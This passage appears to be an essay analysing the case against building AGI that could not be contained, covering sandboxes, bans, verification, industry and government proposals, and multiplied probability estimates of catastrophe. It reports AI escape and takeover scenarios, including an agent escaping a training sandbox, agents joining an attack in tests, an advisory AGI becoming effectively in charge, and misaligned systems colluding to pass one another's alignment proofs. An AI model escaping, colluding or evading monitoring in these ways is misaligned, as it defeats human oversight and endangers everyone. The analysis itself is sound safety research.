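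Irreversibility matters because it prevents people from learning by trial and error. Early steam boilers exploded, engineers worked out why, and later boilers were safer. People could not correct their mistakes this way after an AGI had permanently disempowered humanity. Irreversibility also raises the standard for "reliably". A sandbox that holds nineteen times out of twenty is good protection against a computer worm, but not against an AGI that could permanently end human control the one time it escapes.

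The premise about alignment has some official support. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 to the prime minister from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. That is a demanding standard, though, because a model could fail to meet it through minor overreach.

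All three premises are more plausible for superintelligence than for an AGI of roughly human ability, so the argument is much stronger against building superintelligence. But it may be hard to allow AGI while forbidding superintelligence, since an AGI could do much of the work of designing its successor.

### Two camps with the same advice

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the danger of superintelligence. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* accepts that alignment could work in principle, but not that a sandbox could make an unaligned AI both safe and useful. The case for building a superintelligence then depends entirely on alignment, which they don't think developers have solved.

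In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give similar advice, but their argument doesn't depend on a prediction about superintelligence. They argue that engineers can properly test a system only if its uses are defined. An engineer can check whether a bridge carries certain loads in certain winds, but an AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can list the conditions it has to meet. They urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

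A sandbox offers a partial answer because it can give a general system a defined use. If an AGI could only answer yes or no to questions about whether two drugs interact, pharmacists could test its answers as they would test a drug database. Gebru and Torres could reply that the developers should have built a drug database instead, since it would have no other abilities to worry about if the restrictions failed.

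Testing itself may also be dangerous. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can test safely. A sandbox helps with such a system only if developers already know the sandbox is strong enough to contain it, and they can't learn that beforehand by testing the system.

Gebru and Torres also think the goal itself is a mistake. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an account of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power while talk of "safety" helps its builders evade accountability. This history is more relevant to whether the public should accept the builders' account of the benefits than to whether anyone can test an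 AGI, since a system built for bad reasons may still be testable. A company could also advertise its sandbox as proof of responsibility while its ordinary products did harm that no sandbox addresses.

The two camps agree that developers should not build first and rely on safeguards afterwards, but they disagree about what the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine with extraordinary abilities, whereas Gebru and Torres write sceptically of a "presumably all-knowing system" and worry more about what people do in pursuit of it. Gebru and Torres count the rationalist movement, in which Yudkowsky is a leading figure, among the ideologies behind that pursuit.

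Yudkowsky and Soares would change their minds for different reasons than Gebru and Torres would. A proven method of alignment would remove Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection, but Gebru and Torres would still ask who had defined the aims and who would hold the power. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave in place the general-purpose models that Gebru and Torres already object to.

### Whether competition defeats a ban

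Vinge thought a ban would fail even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so forbidding them merely ensures that someone else gets them first.

This fits awkwardly with his view that confinement is impractical. If he is right, the winner of the race may get a machine it doesn't control, which is no advantage. A government that believed this would want to stop everyone, including itself, from building the machine, even if its rivals were trying to build it.

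Vinge's argument still holds in a weaker form because the steps toward AGI before the last one are valuable and nobody knows which step is the last. Governments and companies will also disagree about the danger, and those most confident that AGI is safe may go ahead. If eight developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that their AGI was safe to build, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would make that mistake.

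In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that competition makes the outcome certain. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation changes what the market rewards. A company has less reason to race towards a product it could not legally sell. This is a good reply within one country, but it does not solve the problem of rivals abroad.

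Some supporters of a ban on AGI that could not be contained propose a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent is encouraging in that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. But a treaty against uncontainable AGI might have to succeed everywhere, because a single system that escaped could harm countries that had complied.

### What waiting would cost

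A ban would also delay or prevent whatever good an AGI could do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

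Amodei therefore seems to accept that the argument against building is valid but reject its premise about alignment. He objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, because they depend on how carefully people train, inspect and restrict their models. This is true, but care helps only if there is a method that works when applied carefully. If the AI Security Institute is right that no known method makes a model behave consistently as intended, even a very careful company would be relying on a method that nobody has found yet.

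How much a delay would lose depends on whose benefits are counted. Suppose AGI would bring the same benefits every year for a thousand years. A ten-year delay loses 1% of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by slightly more than one percentage point. For people alive today, who might enjoy the benefits for only forty years, the same delay loses a quarter, so it would have to lower the risk by about 25 points. A catastrophe would also take away the lives people already have, which strengthens the case for waiting in both calculations. But during the delay, some people would die of diseases that an AGI might have cured, and benefits to later generations would not make up for their loss.

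Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a misaligned superintelligence would not deliver the benefits anyway. Gebru and Torres's advice suggests that researchers could instead pursue some of the same benefits with systems built for defined tasks. They could train one system to predict how proteins fold and another to read X-rays without building an AGI. It is hard to know how many of the benefits expected of AGI such tools could provide, since a general system might also solve problems nobody has thought to define.

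### Checking that nobody builds

Even countries that wanted a ban would hesitate to sign one if they couldn't tell whether the others were complying. An inspector can't look for "AGI" when researchers disagree about what the term means, and the boundary between an advanced AGI and a superintelligence is no clearer. A ban would have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre or the computing power used to train a model.

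Large clusters of chips are difficult to hide because they use a lot of electricity and few companies make the chips. But looking for large clusters becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 3,000 in five years. This is a real concern because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computing power, according to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

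Inspectors could also work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could notice a forbidden project much sooner than someone counting chips from outside. But they can only check companies that let them in, so detecting a secret government project would require a treaty with inspection rights or spying.

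A treaty would still be useful if inspectors missed some small experiments, as long as they detected any large project before it finished. The largest project they could safely miss would get smaller as AI development became more efficient, so maintaining the treaty would be harder than signing it.

### The AGI that a race produces

Competition also affects how well developers would contain any AGI they built, because strict containment slows them down. Suppose five developers are equally able, and their safety measures would delay them by zero, three, six, nine and twelve months. The average delay is six months, but the developer who accepts no delay builds the first AGI.

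A survey of the industry's sandboxes could therefore be misleading, because the first AGI may be developed in one of the worst. There is more reason to hope that people could contain an AGI, given enough time and care, than that they will contain the one a race produces.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company in a race can stop for a while, but not how long it would stop if its rivals were about to overtake it.

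Selection of this kind creates a problem for a careful company that decides alone not to build, because its withdrawal removes one of the better sandboxes and may leave the others running. Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Karpf is less willing to rely on a company's good example, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

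If the law required all five developers to spend six months on containment, the careful ones would fall behind much less by doing it. Amodei makes a similar point about safety in general, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

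### Proposals to prohibit or slow down

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The prohibition would prevent superintelligence from being built until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". These terms roughly match the premises of the argument against building, since they require evidence that people could align or control the system. In September 2026, lawmakers introduced bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States, but no government has enacted one. Such a ban would still allow an AGI of roughly human ability, provided that someone could define where superintelligence begins.

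On 30 November 2026, Amodei, OpenAI and the British government each put forward a proposal that stops short of prohibition. Amodei's would act on all three conditions. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, which could reveal misalignment before release. The government could also block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk, and so prevent a dangerous system from being built. Evaluators inside the companies would check safety practices, including containment.

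He also wants a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. One way is to make a much more capable model wait before it can help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. The 14-day wait is a form of containment, because it keeps a possibly misaligned model away from its successor's code. Two weeks may be long enough to notice overreach, but probably not to detect hostile aims.

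To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment, block China's remote access to data centres, and protect models from theft. If these measures work, they answer part of Vinge's objection, but they might also make China less willing to agree to limits of its own. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that, outside Anthropic, the proposals have had a "chilly reception" in the United States.

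### A cap on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in *People must remain in control of the future*, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

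The proposed cap on superintelligence would restrict what can be built, and it does not assume misalignment. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes the warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so permission to build would depend partly on the prospects for containment.

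OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has a point if the companies decide for themselves when a limit can rise, but the criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides, because a limit that rises only when the evidence is good enough can stay in place for a long time.

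The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous amount of writing. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that really came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure the week before and published the company's own figures.

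Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

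Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to prevent uncontrollable AI could therefore make the AI that companies do build more likely to be misaligned. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's worry that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and so advance quickly once the limit rose.

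A cap might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity gained capability 52% as fast as the best ones did. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they would behave the same way, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

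Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful measure for containment, because a model with modest general ability could still be dangerous if its operators couldn't tell what it was doing.

### Control as a condition

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, started from the outcome he wanted rather than a measurement. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He hopes to reach a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

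- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail concerns both misalignment and containment, since people can step in only if they can still limit what the system does. Openness and outside checks would help enforce it, but nothing on the list directly forbids building AGI.

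Burnham's principle might still forbid it. If humans must always retain control, developers should not build a system that nobody knows how to control. His AI Security Institute had just told him that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. Taken literally, the principle would require developers to stop until that evidence existed. So far, Burnham has asked them to be transparent and responsible, and has offered the institute's help in evaluating their models.

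## How the conditions combine into an estimate of risk

Whether people should build AGI depends partly on how likely a disaster is. No single premise of the containment argument determines that likelihood, so estimating the risk requires giving each premise a probability and multiplying them.

### Multiplying the premises

Let B stand for "developers build AGI", M for "it is misaligned", E for "it escapes" and C for "a catastrophe follows". A vertical bar means "given that", so P(M | B) is the probability that the AGI is misaligned, given that developers build one. The probability that all four happen is

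P(B, M, E, C) = P(B) × P(M | B) × P(E | B, M) × P(C | B, M, E)

The formula leaves out the premise that developers try to confine the AGI, because for now that premise is assumed true in the example. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, the multiplication rule doesn't require the events to be independent. Each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. P(E | B, M), for instance, is the chance that a *misaligned* AGI escapes, which may be very different from the chance for AGIs in general.

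Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that developers build AGI, 0.3 that it is misaligned if they do, 0.6 that it escapes if it is misaligned, and 0.5 that its escape leads to catastrophe. Out of 1,000 possible futures, developers build AGI in 500. It is misaligned in 150 of these, escapes in 90 and causes a catastrophe in 45, so the risk is 4.5%. If AGI is much less likely and nothing else changes, the total falls by the same factor:

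| | AGI fairly likely | AGI unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| It is misaligned, if they build it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It escapes, if it is misaligned | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe follows, if it escapes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total risk | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Risk given that developers build AGI | 9% | 9% |

In this example, sandboxes fail to hold a misaligned AGI 60% of the time. The total risk is as low as 0.45% only because developers will probably never build an AGI. If they did, the risk would rise to 9%, and anyone who had taken the low total as evidence that sandboxes work would discover how often they fail at the time they were needed most.

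Even if no sandbox could contain an AGI, it would not follow that one will escape. If the probability of escape in the right-hand column were 1, the chance that a misaligned AGI ever escaped would still be only 1.5%, and the total risk would be 0.75%.

People make both mistakes more easily because they often quote a single number, their "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains that this typically means the probability of human extinction within the century, whereas p(doom | TAI) means the probability of extinction after transformative AI arrives. (Transformative AI, or TAI, could do every economically valuable task better than people, a somewhat higher standard than AGI.) Two people who agree on every figure in the right-hand column could therefore answer 0.45% and 9%, if one gives the first probability and the other gives the second.

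### Two kinds of AGI

Even someone who knows the formula can easily misapply it by using an average over all AGIs where it needs the figure for misaligned ones.

Suppose developers are equally likely to build either of two kinds of AGI. One kind has a 0.1 chance of being misaligned and a 0.1 chance of escaping. The other has a 0.5 chance of being misaligned and a 0.9 chance of escaping. The true probability that the AGI is misaligned and escapes is

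0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.23

Multiplying the average chance of misalignment (0.3) by the average chance of escape (0.5) gives 0.15, which is too low. Five out of six misaligned AGIs are of the more dangerous kind, so a misaligned AGI has about a 77% chance of escaping rather than 50%.

This could easily happen. A careless company may train its AGI badly and also build it a weak sandbox, and a very capable AGI may be harder both to align and to contain. The error can also go the other way. If developers noticed signs of misalignment and responded with stronger sandboxes, the AGIs most likely to be misaligned would be the least likely to escape. Swapping the two escape figures in the example lowers the true probability to 7%, while the averages still give 15%. So even an accurate average failure rate for the industry's sandboxes would not be enough to estimate the risk without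 knowing which sandboxes the misaligned AGIs were in.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known estimates of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He asked how likely such systems were to destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070, an outcome he called an existential catastrophe. He divided the question into a series of premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

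| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
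| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had already warned that the figures were unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

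He put the chance that the incentives would be weak at 20%, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler expects. He also thought smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would in his view still be very far from the end of human control.

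Carlsmith's 5% and the invented 4.5% measure different things, though the numbers are close. None of his premises concerns escape from a sandbox. The dangerous systems in his argument are ones that people have deployed, so a sandbox that held throughout testing would reduce his estimate only if the tests persuaded developers not to deploy the system. Restrictions that stay in place after deployment would help more, because he counts a system as aligned in practice if it never seeks power in the situations it actually encounters, and physical constraints and monitoring can help ensure that.

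His total also combines the chance that such systems become possible with the danger they would pose. Dividing the total by his probability for the first premise gives a risk of about 8% if they do become possible by 2070.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Yudkowsky distrusts the whole method. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates his argument with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

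Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable at the start. He thinks Silver was wrong to keep the later stages at 50%, because a candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably much stronger than he first seemed. It is hard to imagine beforehand how much one would learn from seeing him survive. The same problem affects the containment argument. If an AGI turned out to be misaligned and then defeated a sandbox that its developers trusted, people would have learned either that the AGI was very capable or that its developers lacked skill, and both would make catastrophe more likely.

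He also says that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle and forget that an event can happen without passing through every listed stage. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the first point to Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. If someone gives each of n premises a probability of about a half, the result is about 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six premises give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Soares finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

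Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. When he estimated Carlsmith's six premises separately, he got 69%, and he took this as a sign that splitting the argument into more premises had lowered his estimate too. But that difference is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of premises.

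Carlsmith had discussed this kind of bias in his report and tried a version with three premises. With figures of 65%, 35% and 20%, it again came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't determine his answer, because he already knew the result of the longer version. He replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to go a certain way. For example, someone estimating the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, should multiply probabilities.

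Splitting an argument into steps can also make a disaster look likely. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent about it. Multiplying cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more extreme example. If someone thinks a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year is a reasonable guess and applies it to a hundred years, they get a 63% chance of extinction.

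In contrast to Soares's example, Cappelen and colleagues describe survival as requiring only one success. They list four ways humanity could survive: researchers never manage to make AI extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Disaster requires all four to fail, so if each had a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%. For the risk to be one in a thousand, each would need about an 82% chance of succeeding.

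These figures are more demanding than they may sound, because each has to hold after the other protections have failed. A race that defeated a ban would probably also rush the alignment work and weaken the monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. Their conclusion seems right about risks of one in a thousand, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near Soares's 77%.

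Harms's main target is a 2.6% estimate by a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who was reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The estimate has five steps:

- There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents.
- There is a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned.
- There is a 30% chance that better methods then fail to fix the problem.
- There is a 40% chance that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss.
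- There is an 80% chance that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone.

The blogger knew about the fallacy and said each figure already accounted for the earlier failures. Harms replies that saying so is not enough. For instance, if ordinary training and the best alternatives had both failed, the problem would probably be harder than anyone had thought, and the people in charge might also be worse at noticing a near miss.

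The multiplication rule is still correct. Someone who doubts the result can recalculate it with fewer premises, also estimate the total directly, and investigate if the answers are far apart. Even if the total is unreliable, splitting the estimate into premises is useful because it shows that Soares and Carlsmith disagree much more about whether alignment is hard than about whether the systems will become possible.

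### Disaster without an escape

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala argues that there are many routes to disaster and that blocking one leaves the others open. This is a different answer to critics who say that the argument relies on a long series of events. Each extra route makes disaster more likely, even though a route becomes less likely with every premise it requires.

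The total risk can rise when the premise that developers try to confine the AGI becomes less likely. In the invented figures, the probability that developers build a misaligned AGI is 0.15. If the probability that they confine it is only 0.7, the route through the sandbox has a probability of 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3.15%, down from 4.5%. But if an unconfined AGI is as dangerous as one that has escaped, the route without a sandbox adds 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 2.25%, which brings the total to 5.4%.

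Sotala lists several reasons why people might free an AGI on purpose. A company may expect it to run the business better than human managers. Its developers may believe that it is safe, or think that confining it is wrong. Someone close to death might release a dangerous AGI because even a small chance of a cure is better than none. Sotala cites automated trading as evidence that companies will accept risks for profit, since it continued after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

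An AGI could also gain power without leaving the sandbox. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala describes an AGI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. The AGI is effectively in charge, although people still formally make every decision.

Sotala agrees with the critics that any one detailed story is unlikely, and this is also true of each of his own scenarios. Listing many routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as listing many premises can shrink it. Ten independent routes with only a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance of disaster. Some routes may also describe the same event. For example, if an AGI persuades its keepers that it is safe and they release it, that could count as both an escape by persuasion and a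 voluntary release. An estimator should therefore divide the possibilities into routes that don't overlap before adding up their probabilities.

### Many AGIs and many developers

The figures so far are for a single AGI, but if one developer can build an AGI, others probably can too. Suppose there are twenty AGIs, each with a 5% chance of escaping. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is

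1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

To bring this back down to 5%, each AGI's chance of escape would have to be about 0.26%, so each sandbox would have to be roughly one-twentieth as likely to fail. A failure rate that a single company might find tolerable could therefore be far too high for the whole industry.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all twenty AGIs ran in the same sandbox software and the whole 5% risk came from one possible flaw in it, the chance of at least one escape would be only 5%, but all twenty would probably get out together. Separate developers share some software and some ideas about how to build sandboxes, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 64%. AGIs that could communicate might also help each other escape, as agents did in OpenAI's tests in July 2026, when hundreds joined the same attack.

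Containing one AGI does not prevent another developer's AGI from getting out. Sotala makes this point with a group of cautious researchers who contain their AGI, only for another group to build one and set it free. If the cautious group's AGI has a 5% chance of escaping and the other group's has an independent 50% chance, the probability of at least one escape is 52.5%. A perfect sandbox for the cautious group's AGI would reduce that only to 50%.

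A good sandbox may even increase the number of AGIs. In *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala notes that other projects have time to catch up while the first AGIs remain contained. Containment therefore mostly provides time, though this isn't an argument for releasing the first AGI. Cautious developers could use that time to help others build better sandboxes or to persuade governments to require them.

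Rivals might also change when a misaligned AGI acts. An AGI with no rivals can wait until it is almost certain to succeed, but Sotala argues that one with rivals may act early, despite poor odds, because another AGI could otherwise succeed first. Early attempts are more likely to fail, which improves humanity's chances of survival, but they could still kill millions of people, and the disorder afterwards might make the next AGI harder to control.

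Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes isolating several very different superintelligences and having them check one another's proofs that they are aligned. Negozio expects that systems unable to communicate could agree consistently only by telling the truth, because their lies would probably differ.

Negozio's proof assumes that a dishonest system agrees with any other system only half the time, as if by chance. But several misaligned systems that all wanted to get out might each approve every proof because that is the obvious lie to tell, and they would then agree perfectly without communicating. He acknowledges another drawback, that keeping many superintelligences increases the risk that at least one escapes.

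### Preparing for an AGI that may never come

Developers and governments have to decide how much to spend on containment before they know whether anyone will build AGI. In the simplest calculation, preparing is worthwhile if

cost < P(B) × r × L

where r is how much the preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe if developers built AGI, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose better sandboxes would halve the chance of escape in the invented example. The risk given AGI would fall from 9% to 4.5%, so r is 0.045. If L is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and AGI has only a 5% chance of being built, it would be worth spending up to $225 billion. The money would probably turn out to have been unnecessary, but so does most money spent on fire insurance.

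Engineers could design and test sandboxes now and leave the expensive air-gapped data centres until AGI looked closer. Waiting saves money if AGI never comes, but it is safe only if there is enough warning to finish the data centres before AGI is built. Some preparations, such as fixing flaws that ordinary hackers could exploit, are worth paying for whether or not AGI is built.

The calculation assumes that preparing does not make AGI more likely, but trust in better sandboxes might. If P(B) rose from 5% to 12% while the chance of escape halved, the total risk would rise from 0.45% to 0.54%. Halving the chance of escape reduces the total risk only if P(B) less than doubles.

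A low estimate may also depend on people taking precautions. Bentham's Bulldog's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a global ban. Harms calls it a "bad take" to say that the risk is low because people might stop. If readers took such an estimate as a reason against a ban, they would make the estimate too low.

The economists Growiec and Prettner compare the possible futures by how much they would benefit people. They ask what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to avoid extinction, and find that even a low risk would justify large investments in safety. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, it might be better not to develop transformative AI at all, unless there is no limit to how well off people can be at a given time. In that case, the benefits of AI could outweigh the possible loss of the whole future, but the planner would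 still pay a lot to reduce the risk. The result supports spending on containment only to the extent that containment reduces the risk, and that reduction is much harder to measure than the cost of containment.

A common objection to this kind of reasoning is that it can justify anything, because a large enough loss makes up for any small probability. Suppose someone claims that a certain street lamp will cause a disaster worth 10^20 dollars unless the council replaces it. If the council gives the claim a probability of 10^−15, the expected loss is $100,000, far more than the price of a lamp. But replacing the lamp for this reason would be absurd, because nobody has any basis for choosing 10^−15 over a number a million times smaller, and replacing the lamp might just as well cause the disaster.

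The case for preparing to contain AGI differs from this as long as its probabilities are a few percent, or even a few tenths of a percent, because people often insure themselves against smaller risks. There is also evidence about each premise, such as how often sandboxes fail and whether trained systems exceed their limits. New evidence could lower the estimate enough to make the spending pointless.

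The objection does succeed against someone who concedes that AGI is almost impossible but makes up for it by counting trillions of people who might never be born. That argument no longer depends on anything known about AGI. It could also support building AGI as fast as possible, since it is just as easy to imagine trillions of people whom AGI would make happy. The simple calculation does not have this problem when the stakes are more ordinary. If the chance of AGI were one in a billion and the loss were still $100 trillion, halving the chance of escape would be worth $4,500.
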